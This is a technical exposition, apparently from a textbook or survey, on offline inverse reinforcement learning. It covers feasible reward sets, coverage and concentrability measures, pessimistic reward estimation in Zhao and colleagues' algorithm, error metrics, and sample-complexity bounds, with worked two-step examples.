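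Suppose a guest declines wine at every party. The guest may dislike wine, or may like it but want to avoid a headache the next morning. If the record contains only evenings without wine, both explanations are possibly feasible. Only the first can be surely feasible, because the record contains no evidence that wine leads to headaches. An analyst who accepts only surely feasible rewards will therefore never conclude that the guest likes wine but resisted it, even if that is true.

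The restriction applies to the reward for the expert's action relative to the alternatives, and it leaves the values of the destination states open. In the two-step environment, for any $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1, some surely feasible reward has those values, because $x-y$ can be as large as 2. The new action from the earlier example leads from the start to $s_2$ and gives the same reward as $a_1$. An agent should take it if $v > u$ and refuse it if $v < u$, and the sub-feasible set contains rewards of both kinds. So a learner can be certain that a reward explains the expert's behaviour in the old environment without knowing whether it predicts the expert's behaviour in a new one.

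The super-feasible set keeps explanations based on consequences, including the reward that makes the action pleasant and its destination bad. But it excludes very little, because with expert-only data the learner can rule out a reward only if some alternative would have beaten the expert's choice even after leading to the worst possible state. Requiring certainty therefore removes most explanations based on self-restraint, while requiring only possibility allows almost any of them if the feared consequence is bad enough. One could also relax the certainty requirement by tolerating a small loss for the expert, so that an alternative could give slightly more reward than the expert's action.

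### Knowing where another action leads

The restriction disappears for any single action whose consequences the learner knows, provided they differ from those of the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the transition probabilities of a non-expert action $a$ in a state the expert reaches, and they are not the same as those of $a^E$, then some surely feasible reward pays more for $a$ than for $a^E$. (The action must come before the last step, since otherwise its destination is irrelevant.)

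We can choose later rewards that make the expert's action lead somewhere better. Because the two sets of probabilities differ, some next state is more likely after $a^E$ than after $a$, by an amount $\delta > 0$. Let every action in that state have reward 1 at the next step, and let all other rewards from then on be 0. Expected future reward is then $\delta$ higher after $a^E$ than after $a$. This holds in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$, because the learner knows the next-state probabilities of both actions and no later transition matters. The immediate reward can therefore be 0 for $a^E$ and up to $\delta$ for $a$ without making the expert's choice suboptimal. Up to and including this step, every other non-expert action on the expert's path has reward −1, which cancels the most future reward it could lead to. All other rewards are 0.

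In the two-step environment, a learner that knows $q$ can use the original inequality, $x-y \ge q(v-u)$, instead of the worst case. If $q=1$, the reward with the pleasant action and the bad destination moves from possibly to surely feasible. The learner can now defend the explanation that the expert would enjoy $a_2$ but avoids it because of $s_2$. It still can't show that this is the expert's actual reward, because the penalty reward and the zero reward remain feasible. Knowing more about the environment makes more rewards surely feasible and can also rule others out. With $q=1$, for example, the reward that is 1 at the start and in $s_2$ is no longer feasible.

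This knowledge can also come from a novice who sometimes plays $a_2$ by mistake, or from a reliable physical model of what the action does. For this reason, Lazzati and colleagues use a second dataset besides the expert's own. In the example of the guest, records of other people's mornings after drinking wine would help, provided that wine affects the guest in the same way.

How far the restriction loosens depends on how much the two actions' consequences differ. With rewards between −1 and 1, a surely feasible reward can be at most $2q$ higher for $a_2$ than for $a_1$. If $a_2$ leads to $s_2$ only one time in twenty, that limit is 0.1, so even a very low reward in $s_2$ could offset only a small immediate advantage for $a_2$. If $q=0$, the two actions have the same consequences, and the reward for the expert's action must be at least as high as the reward for the alternative. The restriction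 then holds for the expert's actual reward, and no further data would remove it.

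## How coverage is measured

With unlimited data, coverage of a state-action pair depends only on whether the behaviour policy ever visits it, but with a few thousand trajectories it also depends on how often. A pair that appears in one trajectory out of ten thousand is in the behaviour policy's support, but a dataset of a thousand trajectories probably won't contain it. Theorems about finite datasets therefore assume that the behaviour policy visits certain pairs often enough. They differ in which pairs this assumption applies to and in how they measure "often enough".

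Most of the measures start from a ratio. Pick a policy $\pi$ that matters for the question, such as the expert's policy or the best policy for some reward, and write $d^b$ for the visitation distribution of the behaviour policy. The visitation ratio for a pair at step $h$ is

$$\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}.$$

A ratio of 20 means the behaviour policy visits the pair one twentieth as often as $\pi$ does. The ratio counts as zero if neither policy ever visits the pair, and it is infinite if only $\pi$ visits it.

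### From every policy to one

The strongest condition limits this ratio for every policy at once. In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) call this all-policy coverage and use a branching tree to show how large the ratio can become. Suppose each action leads to a separate branch and branches never rejoin. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ action sequences, and for each one, some policy follows it with certainty. Any behaviour policy has to divide its probability among all the sequences, so it follows at least one of them with probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|^H$ or less, and the ratio at the end of that sequence is at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$. With two actions and twenty steps, that is more than a million. If a small number $d$ of hidden factors governs the transitions, however, a well-chosen data distribution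 can keep every ratio below $|\mathcal{A}|\,d$, even with a very large number of states.

Single-policy concentrability limits the ratio for one chosen policy only. In its worst-case form, the coefficient is the largest ratio at any pair and step:

$$C^{\pi}_{\max} = \max_{h,s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}.$$

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that this coefficient is never below 1, because both distributions add up to one and so $\pi$ can't visit every pair less often than the behaviour policy does. They also describe a clipped version, which caps the numerator at $1/|\mathcal{S}|$. Suppose the data are spread evenly over all state-action pairs at every step, and at some step $\pi$ is certain to visit one particular pair. The ordinary coefficient is then $|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|$, while the clipped one is $|\mathcal{A}|$.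 Many of the theorems for the ordinary coefficient also hold for the clipped one.

Zhao and colleagues use a weaker condition, which limits an average of the ratios instead of the largest:

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{H|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}.$$

The two coefficients differ in a problem with one state and two steps, in which $\pi$ plays the same action both times. The behaviour policy always plays that action at the first step, but only one time in twenty at the second. The ratios are $1/1 = 1$ and $1/0.05 = 20$, so the worst-case coefficient is 20 and the average is $(1+20)/2 = 10.5$. With ten steps, nine with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 20, the worst case would still be 20, but the average would fall to 2.9. If the behaviour policy never played the action at one of the steps, the ratio there would be infinite, and so would both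 coefficients.

The divisor $H|\mathcal{S}|$ suits deterministic policies, which take one action per state and step and so have at most $H|\mathcal{S}|$ non-zero ratios. For such a policy, the average never exceeds the worst case, and it can be below 1 if the policy visits few states. A policy that mixes actions can have more non-zero ratios. If it mixes four actions in every state, visits every state at every step, and generated the data itself, every ratio is 1 but the "average" is 4. Zhao and colleagues take the coefficient to be 1 when the data come from the expert, which is a valid upper bound if the expert is deterministic.

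The weakest condition, adopted by Lazzati and colleagues, is that the behaviour policy plays the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert reaches. For a deterministic expert in a finite problem, this is the same as requiring the expert's worst-case coefficient to be finite, because a behaviour policy that sometimes plays the expert's action at every step will sometimes reach each state the expert reaches. But the condition doesn't limit how large the coefficient can be. Suppose the behaviour policy plays the expert's action half the time at each step, and any departure leads away from the expert's path for good. After ten steps the ratio is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Lazzati and colleagues add that they could drop even this condition by pooling the expert's trajectories with the others, though this would complicate the analysis.

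### Rare pairs and rarely played actions

The inner and outer sets that a learner can recover from partial data, the sub- and super-feasible sets, depend on the behaviour policy's support. To estimate them, a learner has to find out what the support is, which means seeing each pair in it at least once. How hard this is depends on the smallest non-zero visitation probability, which Lazzati and colleagues write as $\rho_{\min}$. If a trajectory contains a given pair with probability $\rho$, then $n$ independent trajectories all miss it with probability $(1-\rho)^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, the learner needs

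$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\rho)\bigr)}.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a pair with $\rho = 0.05$, this gives $2.996/0.0513 = 58.4$, so 59 trajectories. For $\rho = 0.001$ it gives 2,995. For small $\rho$, the number needed is roughly $3/\rho$. Seeing every rare pair in the same dataset takes more trajectories, but the number grows more slowly than the number of pairs. For a hundred pairs with probability 0.001 each, 7,598 trajectories are enough, because each pair then has at most a 0.0005 chance of being missed, and the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

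These figures are for a single sighting. If the expert is deterministic, one sighting in a state is enough to show which action the expert takes there, but estimating the transition probabilities takes many visits.

A dataset can have good visitation ratios but a poor $\rho_{\min}$. Suppose the expert generates the data and passes through a certain state once in a thousand runs. Every ratio is 1 or 0, but a thousand trajectories still have a 37% chance of missing that state. Missing it matters for recovering a set of rewards exactly, but hardly matters for estimating the expert's average performance, because whatever happens there affects only one run in a thousand. A larger $\rho_{\min}$ also does not necessarily mean better coverage. If a behaviour policy starts trying a new action once in ten thousand runs, the learner could eventually learn more, but $\rho_{\min}$ falls to 0.0001 or less.

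An expert who mixes actions raises a similar problem within a single state. The well-posedness constant $\Delta$ of Zhao and colleagues is a lower limit on the probability of any action the expert ever plays:

$$\pi^E_h(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \Delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi^E_h(a \mid s) > 0.$$

A deterministic expert has $\Delta = 1$. If the expert plays some action one time in a hundred, the learner must see 299 of the expert's choices in that state for a 95% chance of observing it. If the behaviour policy reaches the state in only one trajectory out of twenty, the learner needs 5,990 trajectories for the same chance. The reward mapping treats all actions the expert ever plays in a state as equally good, so a learner that misses one would allow rewards that make it worse than the others.

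The constant is unnecessary in two cases. If the expert labels each recorded action by whether the expert would ever take it, one label is enough for that action, however rarely the expert takes it. Zhao and colleagues also drop the constant when they measure the error along the expert's path, the data cover that path, and the rewards the mapping produces stay between −1 and 1. An action the expert almost never takes then has almost no weight in the error.

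### Coverage in ordinary offline reinforcement learning

The concentrability conditions come from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the rewards or finds them in the data, and looks for a good policy. Chen and colleagues trace the all-policy condition to analyses from 2007 onwards and the single-policy condition to work from around 2020. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) includes a table comparing the methods. The classic method of fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to estimates of future reward, needs data that cover every policy. Most of the newer methods in the table need data that cover only one good policy.

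An example from Chen and colleagues with two slot machines shows why the older methods need so much coverage. The first machine pays 1 on average and the second pays 0, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each payment. The data contain $N-1$ plays of the first machine and one play of the second. The best policy is to play the first machine, so its coefficient is $N/(N-1)$, which is close to the ideal value of 1 when $N$ is large. But a learner that picks the machine with the higher average payment in the data picks the wrong one at least 7.5% of the time, however large $N$ is, because the second machine's average comes from a single play and can be high by chance.

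Pessimism solves this problem by having the learner subtract a penalty from each average and pick the machine with the highest result. One penalty that Chen and colleagues use is $\sqrt{2\ln(4A/\delta)/N_a}$, where $A$ is the number of machines, $N_a$ is the number of plays of machine $a$, and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 3.2 for a machine with one play and 0.03 for one with ten thousand. The learner would now pick the second machine only if its only play paid more than 4, which happens in fewer than one in ten thousand datasets.

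The pessimistic learner's loss then depends only on its uncertainty about the best machine. Its estimates for machines with few plays may be badly wrong, but they are almost always too low, so they don't lead it to a bad choice. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payment, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coefficient of the best policy, and it doesn't need to know $C$. The same argument applies to any other policy, so if the data miss the best policy but cover a decent one, the learner does nearly as well as the decent one. Uehara and Sun prove a guarantee of this kind for general environments if the learner starts with a class of possible transition models that includes the true one. The comparison policy may even base its actions on the whole history of the run.

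For problems with finitely many states and actions, Chen and colleagues report that researchers have recently settled how many samples a learner needs in several of the major settings, though not in all. In one of the settled cases, up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\, C}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

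This rate applies to problems without a fixed end, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. A pessimistic algorithm achieves it at every level of accuracy, and no algorithm can do better. Similar results hold for a fixed horizon. For a learner with a simulator, $|\mathcal{A}|$ replaces $C$ in the rate, so good offline data can require fewer samples than evenly spread queries. The number of samples needed can also be far smaller than the number of unknown transition probabilities, which is about ten million with a thousand states and ten actions, so a learner can find a good policy without knowing most of the environment.

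Less is settled for large state spaces. If the states are continuous, two policies that behave similarly may never visit exactly the same state, so the ratio can be infinite. Jiang and Xie describe finer measures for this case. For instance, if the learner's estimates are linear in a few features, the data only have to vary along the combinations of features that the chosen policy encounters. But the pessimistic algorithms with guarantees are hard to run faithfully with neural networks, and it is still an open problem how to optimise efficiently over a policy class specified separately from the value estimates.

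### When the reward is unknown

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the reward determines which policy the data should cover. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and each candidate reward has its own best policy. If a reward makes $s_2$ valuable, its best policy may start with $a_2$, and a learner needs data on that policy to test the reward. Every deterministic policy is the best one for some reward, such as the reward that gives 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others. Covering the best policy for every possible reward therefore means covering all policies, a requirement that single-policy concentrability was meant to avoid.

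The expert's policy is optimal for the true reward, and data covering that policy are enough for imitation. Deciding whether a reward is feasible also requires data on the alternatives, because the learner must compare the expert's actions with them. The learner can reject a reward after finding one alternative in the data that beats the expert under it, but accepting a reward requires ruling out every such alternative, including those missing from the data.

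Pessimism about unseen actions fills this gap when the learner knows the reward, but not when it has to infer it. A learner that knows the reward and has only the expert's trajectories can assume the worst about $a_2$, play $a_1$, and be sure of doing as well as the expert, though it may miss something better. If a learner inferring the reward makes the same assumption, it will judge the expert optimal under many rewards for which $a_2$ would have been better.

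The table gives the measures for four behaviour policies in the two-step environment, with $q=1$ and an expert who always plays $a_1$. The average is over six step-state pairs, since there are two steps and three states.

| Behaviour policy | Worst case, expert | Average, expert | Worst case, all policies | Smallest non-zero visitation probability | Reveals where $a_2$ leads from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
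| The expert's own | 1 | 0.33 | infinite | 1 | no |
| Plays $a_1$ 95% of the time at each step | 1.11 | 0.36 | 400 | 0.0025 | yes |
| Chooses uniformly at random | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | yes |
| $a_1$ at the start, then always $a_2$ | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 | no |

The expert's own data are the best of the four by both single-policy measures, but they contain nothing about $a_2$. If the behaviour policy instead departs from the expert's action 5% of the time, 59 trajectories have a 95% chance of including at least one that starts with $a_2$, and the expert's coefficient rises only from 1 to 1.11. The figure of 400 in that policy's row makes the data look worse than they are for this purpose, because it comes from playing $a_2$ in $s_2$, where the run ends anyway and the destination is irrelevant. At the first step, the largest ratio for any policy is 20.

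Zhao and colleagues address the first difficulty by having the analyst choose an evaluation policy in advance. The data must cover that policy, and the guarantee on the error of the estimated rewards applies to the states and actions the policy visits. If the analyst chooses the expert's policy and the expert also generated the data, the coverage condition holds automatically. But the guarantee then doesn't limit the error for actions the expert avoids.

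Lazzati and colleagues object that the approach demands too much, since they read its rewards as safe for training a policy only if the behaviour policy covers everything reachable or stays close enough to the expert's. They are right that producing a feasible reward requires no coverage beyond the expert's actions, because the penalty reward, which only restates those actions, makes the expert optimal whatever else the data cover. But explaining the expert's actions by their consequences still requires data on the alternatives.

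## Lowering reward estimates where data are thin

The reward mapping turns any choice of $V$ and $A$ into a feasible reward, but it requires the transition probabilities and the set of actions the expert takes, which an offline learner can only estimate. Zhao and colleagues put these estimates into the mapping and then lower each reward by a penalty that grows as the data become scarcer. They call their algorithm Reward Learning with Pessimism and describe it as the first provably sample-efficient algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning in the standard offline setting.

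The practice of lowering estimates where data are thin comes from ordinary offline learning. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learners that can run experiments usually raise their estimates for uncertain actions instead, which leads them to try those actions and find out what happens. An offline learner can't try anything, so it would never discover that a raised estimate was wrong.

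Zhao and colleagues apply pessimism by lowering the rewards, but in inverse reinforcement learning the term can also mean keeping the learner's policy close to the expert's data. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which speeds up the search for a good policy that many inverse methods have to repeat.

### The algorithm step by step

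The data are $K$ trajectories from the behaviour policy, with expert feedback at every step. The analyst also supplies an error tolerance $\varepsilon$, an allowed failure probability $\delta$, and a set $\Theta$ of pairs $(V,A)$ for which the rewards should be accurate. $\Theta$ can contain every pair within the size limits or only a few of them.

The algorithm first counts how often each action occurs in each state at each step. It estimates the probability of moving to a particular next state as the fraction of those occurrences that led there. If an action never occurs in a state at a given step, the algorithm sets all its transition probabilities there to zero, so the estimated value of the next state is zero too.

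It then lists the expert's actions for each state and step. If the expert names the action they would take, that action goes on the list. If the expert only says whether they would ever take the recorded action, that action goes on the list after one "yes". Naming reveals more when the behaviour policy avoids the expert's choices. Suppose the behaviour policy always played $a_2$ at the start of the two-step environment. An expert who named actions would name $a_1$, but one who answered yes or no would only reject $a_2$, and $a_1$ would stay off the list.

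The list can omit an expert action but can't include a wrong one. When it omits one, the algorithm subtracts $A_h(s,a)$ where the true formula subtracts nothing, so omissions can only lower the estimated reward. Errors in the transition probabilities can raise or lower it, and the penalty has to cover those errors.

With $n$ for the number of visits to the pair (or 1 if there are none), the penalty is

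$$b_h(s,a) = c\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\;\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right]}{n}} + \frac{HL}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\right),\; H\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that the paper doesn't specify, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance of $V_{h+1}$ over the states that followed this pair in the data. The factor $L$ is the product of $\log(H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)$ and $\log\mathcal{N}$. $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of $\Theta$ as the smallest number of value functions needed to have one within $\varepsilon/H$ of every value function in $\Theta$.

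The variance term works like the standard error of an average. The learner needs many visits to estimate an action's average next-state value well if the possible next states have very different values, but it doesn't need to know where the action leads if they all have the same value. The term $HL/n$ protects against small samples, in which the estimated variance can be far too low. For example, if an action's only three visits happened to end in the same state, the estimated variance is zero even if the true variance is large. The term with $\varepsilon/H$ allows for the gap between a value function in $\Theta$ and the nearest one on the finite list. The cap is there because the next state's value can't exceed about $H$ in absolute value.

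The estimated reward is then

$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \widehat{\mathbb{E}}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] - A_h(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is not on the list}\} - b_h(s,a).$$

The output is this formula, which gives one reward for each pair $(V,A)$ that a user supplies from $\Theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalty is at least as large as the transition error at every state, action and step, simultaneously for all pairs in $\Theta$. When this holds, the estimated reward is never higher than the true reward for the same $V$ and $A$, a property that Zhao and colleagues call monotonicity.

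### Many visits, few visits and none

The effect is easier to see with a simplified penalty that leaves out the variance, the logarithms and the constant. Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a pair with $n$ visits and 1 for a pair with none. The last step has no penalty because there is no next state to estimate. In the two-step environment, let $V(\text{start})=1$, $V(s_1)=0$, $V(s_2)=1$ and $A(\text{start},a_2)=0.5$ as before, and suppose that $a_2$ led to $s_2$ in a quarter of its recorded uses.

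| Visits to $a_2$ at the start | Estimated value of next state | Reward before penalty | Penalty | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 (no data) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The true reward for this $V$ and $A$ is $0.5-q$, which can range from −0.5 to 0.5. With no visits, the algorithm returns −0.5, as if $a_2$ were certain to lead to $s_2$.

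The full penalty is harsher on small samples. With $\delta=0.05$, the factor $\log(H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)$ is $\ln 240$, or about 5.5. Even if $\log\mathcal{N}$ is only 1, the term $HL/n$ comes to about 2.7 after four visits, above the cap of 2. A pair with four visits then gets the same penalty as a pair with none. After a hundred visits, the variance term and $HL/n$ together come to about 0.21. (All of these figures still have to be multiplied by $c$.)

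A low estimate at an unvisited pair expresses ignorance and not dislike. The reward from the earlier table with the pleasant action and the bad destination shows how far apart the two can be. That expert gets a reward of 0.75 from $a_2$ and avoids it only because it always leads to $s_2$, which is worth −1. The reward corresponds to $V(\text{start})=V(s_1)=0$, $V(s_2)=-1$ and $A(\text{start},a_2)=0.25$. A learner who has never seen $a_2$, but somehow picks exactly these values, computes

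$$\hat r(\text{start},a_2) = 0 - 0 - 0.25 - 1 = -1.25.$$

The action the expert enjoys most now looks like the one it hates most.

The estimated reward alone doesn't show which case applies. With the values in the table, if $a_2$ had been used 10,000 times and had always led to $s_2$, its estimated reward would be −0.51. With no visits the estimate is −0.5, but it then gives no information about $a_2$. Anyone who reports such rewards as findings about a person's preferences should therefore report the visit counts or the penalties next to them.

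This confusion does less harm in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner uses the lowered estimates to choose a policy and can then discard them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the lowered rewards are the result, and people read them as a description of the expert's goals.

### Measuring the error along a policy's path

To say how accurate the estimated mapping is, Zhao and colleagues first define a distance between two rewards. It depends on a policy $\pi$ that the analyst chooses:

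$$d^{\pi}(r,\hat r) = \max_h\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left|V^{\pi}_h(s;r) - V^{\pi}_h(s;\hat r)\right|.$$

At each step, the gap between the reward that $\pi$ will still collect under $r$ and under $\hat r$ is averaged over the states that $\pi$ reaches, and $d^{\pi}(r,\hat r)$ is the largest of these averages. The distance between two reward mappings is the largest $d^{\pi}$ between the rewards they produce from the same pair $(V,A)$, over all pairs in $\Theta$.

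The distance ignores states that $\pi$ never reaches, whereas Metelli and colleagues required accuracy in every state in their simulator studies. Two quite different rewards can therefore have a distance of zero. Suppose $q=1$ and a learner wrongly guesses $q=0$. With the values from the table, the true reward for $a_2$ at the start is −0.5, and the learner's estimate without a penalty is 0.5. The distance is 1 along a policy that opens with $a_2$, but 0 along the expert's policy because the expert never plays $a_2$.

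Comparing rewards that have the same $V$ and $A$ is also stricter than using the Hausdorff metric, which matches each reward with the nearest one in the other set. The nearest reward can't be further away than the one with the same $V$ and $A$, so the Hausdorff distance is never larger, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the distance between two rewards is just the difference in what they give for $a_2$ at the start. The environments with $q=0$ and $q=1$ allow the same range of rewards for that action, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is zero. But if $V(s_1)=0$ and $V(s_2)=1$, the same pair $(V,A)$ gives rewards in the two environments that differ by 1.

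Lindner and colleagues used a different test. They measured how well the policies that are optimal for the estimated reward *in the estimated environment* do in the true environment. Zhao and colleagues show that the resulting distance is zero whenever the learner has the expert's policy right, however wrong its transition probabilities are. This is because the optimal policies for a given $V$ and $A$ are those that avoid every non-expert action with a positive $A$, and this rule doesn't depend on the transitions.

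In their counterexample, every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. Runs start in state 1, and the expert always plays the same action. $V$ is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere at every step, and $A$ is zero. The true mapping gives a reward that totals 1. The estimated mapping gives a reward of 1 for every step in state 1, which totals $H$ because an agent in the true environment never leaves that state. Lindner's distance between the two problems is 0, while Zhao and colleagues' distance is at least $H-1$.

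This example proves the mathematical point but isn't very alarming, because all policies tie under both rewards. The wrong guess about $q$ does more damage. Under that guess, opening with $a_1$ gives 1 and opening with $a_2$ gives 0.5, so the expert's policy is optimal and the reward passes Lindner's test. But in the true environment, opening with $a_2$ gives $0.5+1=1.5$ under the same reward. An agent trained there on this reward therefore opens with $a_2$ and gets 0.5 instead of 1 under the true reward.

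### Why a cautious reward is safe to plan with

In the last example, the estimated reward was exactly right along the expert's path, but an agent using it still chose badly because the estimate was too high elsewhere. Monotonicity rules out such overestimates. With the penalty, a learner that has never seen $a_2$ estimates its reward as −0.5 instead of 0.5, so opening with $a_2$ gives a total reward of 0.5, and the agent plays $a_1$.

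The general argument needs four facts. The estimate $\hat r$ is never higher than the true reward $r$. Some policy $\pi$ loses at most $\bar\varepsilon$ under $r$, compared with the best policy. The totals that $\pi$ collects under $r$ and $\hat r$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. And a planner that works with $\hat r$ finds a policy $\hat\pi$ that loses at most $\varepsilon'$ under $\hat r$. Writing $V^{\pi}(r)$ for the expected total from the start and $V^*(r)$ for the best possible total,

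$$V^{\hat\pi}(r) \;\ge\; V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r) \;\ge\; V^{*}(\hat r)-\varepsilon' \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(\hat r)-\varepsilon' \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(r)-\varepsilon-\varepsilon' \;\ge\; V^{*}(r)-\bar\varepsilon-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

The opening inequality is monotonicity: raising the rewards from $\hat r$ to $r$ can't reduce what $\hat\pi$ collects. The others use, in order, the planner's accuracy, the fact that $\pi$ can't beat the best policy, the closeness of the two rewards along $\pi$, and the near-optimality of $\pi$. So $\hat\pi$ loses at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'+\bar\varepsilon$ under the true reward. (Zhao and colleagues state the bound with $2\bar\varepsilon$, but the chain needs only one.)

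We can't know in advance which policy the planner will choose, so we can't ensure that the data cover it. Monotonicity makes this coverage unnecessary, because the reward estimate has to be accurate only along $\pi$ and can be far too low everywhere else. The penalty lowers reward estimates where data are thin, as it did in the example of the two slot machines.

All the totals in the chain refer to the true environment. If the planner can't act there and has to reuse the same fixed dataset, planning becomes an ordinary offline learning problem, and the planner's errors go into $\varepsilon'$.

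The expert's policy can serve as $\pi$. It is optimal for every reward that the true mapping produces, so $\bar\varepsilon=0$, and the expert's trajectories cover it. A learner can therefore pick any $(V,A)$ in $\Theta$ and, using only the expert's trajectories, train an agent that is nearly optimal under the corresponding true reward.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the expert is already optimal under all of these rewards. In the original environment, the guarantee therefore ensures roughly the performance of a good copy of the expert. It holds separately for each pair $(V,A)$ and doesn't help identify the pair that belongs to the expert's actual reward. The paper also has results for a changed environment, under assumptions about how similar it is to the original.

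### How many trajectories the guarantee needs

The table lists the leading terms, without constants and logarithmic factors. $C^\star$ is an upper bound on the average-form concentrability coefficient of the evaluation policy, the policy along which the analyst measures the error.

| Problem | Trajectories, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation policy that the data cover | $H^4\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\,C^\star\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ |
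| The expert's policy, with true rewards between −1 and 1 | $H^3\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\,C^\star\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The same, with data from a deterministic expert | $H^3\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm, if $\Theta$ contains every $V$ and $A$ | $H^2\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\,C^\star\min(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert,\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert)/\varepsilon^2$ |

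Most of the factors in the first row come out of one short calculation. The gap between the true and the estimated reward at a pair is at most about twice the penalty, so the error along $\pi$ is roughly the sum of the penalties, each weighted by how often $\pi$ visits the pair. A pair with visitation probability $d^b$ appears in about $K d^b$ of the $K$ trajectories. If we keep only the variance term of the penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

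$$\sum_{h,s,a} d^{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\mathrm{Var}}{K d^{b}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} d^{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{L}{K}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}}{d^{b}}}.$$

The sum of ratios under the right-hand root is at most $H|\mathcal{S}|C^\star$, by the definition of the coefficient. Under the left-hand root, the visitation probabilities sum to 1 at each of the $H$ steps and each variance is at most $H^2$, so the sum is at most $H^3$. The product of the two roots is therefore at most $\sqrt{H^4|\mathcal{S}|C^\star L/K}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives the bound.

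Halving the allowed error therefore requires four times as many trajectories, and doubling the horizon requires sixteen times as many. The number of trajectories required is also proportional to $C^\star$, so it doubles if the data cover the evaluation policy half as well. The number of actions does not appear separately in the leading term and matters only if it worsens coverage, as it would if the behaviour policy spread its choices over many actions.

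The factor $\log\mathcal{N}$ appears because the estimate must be accurate for many value functions at once. If $\Theta$ is unrestricted, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is about $|\mathcal{S}|$, and the bound grows with the square of the number of states. For a finite list of candidates, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is only the logarithm of the list's length, about 14 for a million candidates. If the value functions are combinations of a few features, $\log\mathcal{N}$ grows with the number of features rather than the number of states.

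When the evaluation policy is the expert's, the sum under the left-hand root falls from $H^3$ to $H^2$. $V$ is then the value function of the policy that the error measure follows, so the variances along its path add up to the variance of its total reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total is at most $H$ in absolute value, so its variance is at most $H^2$. For any other evaluation policy, $V$ generally isn't that policy's value function, and this reduction isn't available.

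Suppose there are 100 states and ten steps, the data come from a deterministic expert (so $C^\star=1$), and the error allowed in the total is 1. With $\log\mathcal{N}=100$, the general bound is on the order of 100 million trajectories. The bound for the expert's policy is ten million, and the bound for a list of a million candidates is about 1.4 million. These figures are useful for comparing the bounds but not for planning a study, because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and worst-case bounds tend to exceed what a typical problem needs.

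The full bounds have another term that grows as $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it matters less as the required accuracy rises. In the general bound, this term is $H^2|\mathcal{S}|C^\star/(\Delta\varepsilon)$ when the expert names actions, where the well-posedness constant $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero probability the expert gives to any action. In the numerical example, the term would add only about 1% to the total if the expert's rarest action had probability 0.01.

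### What the lower bound leaves open

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on some problems. Such a family of problems exists for any number of states and actions, any horizon and any coverage coefficient of at least 1. An algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every problem in the family needs the number of trajectories in the last row of the table. The family has $\Delta=1$, so the difficulty doesn't come from actions the expert rarely takes.

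With $\Theta$ unrestricted, the algorithm's requirement is of order $H^4|\mathcal{S}|^2C^\star/\varepsilon^2$. The two bounds scale the same way with the coverage coefficient and the accuracy. If there are at least as many actions as states, they also scale the same way with the number of states and differ only by a factor of $H^2$. Most problems have many more states than actions, which adds a factor of $|\mathcal{S}|/|\mathcal{A}|$ to the gap. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, the bounds differ by a factor of 2,000.

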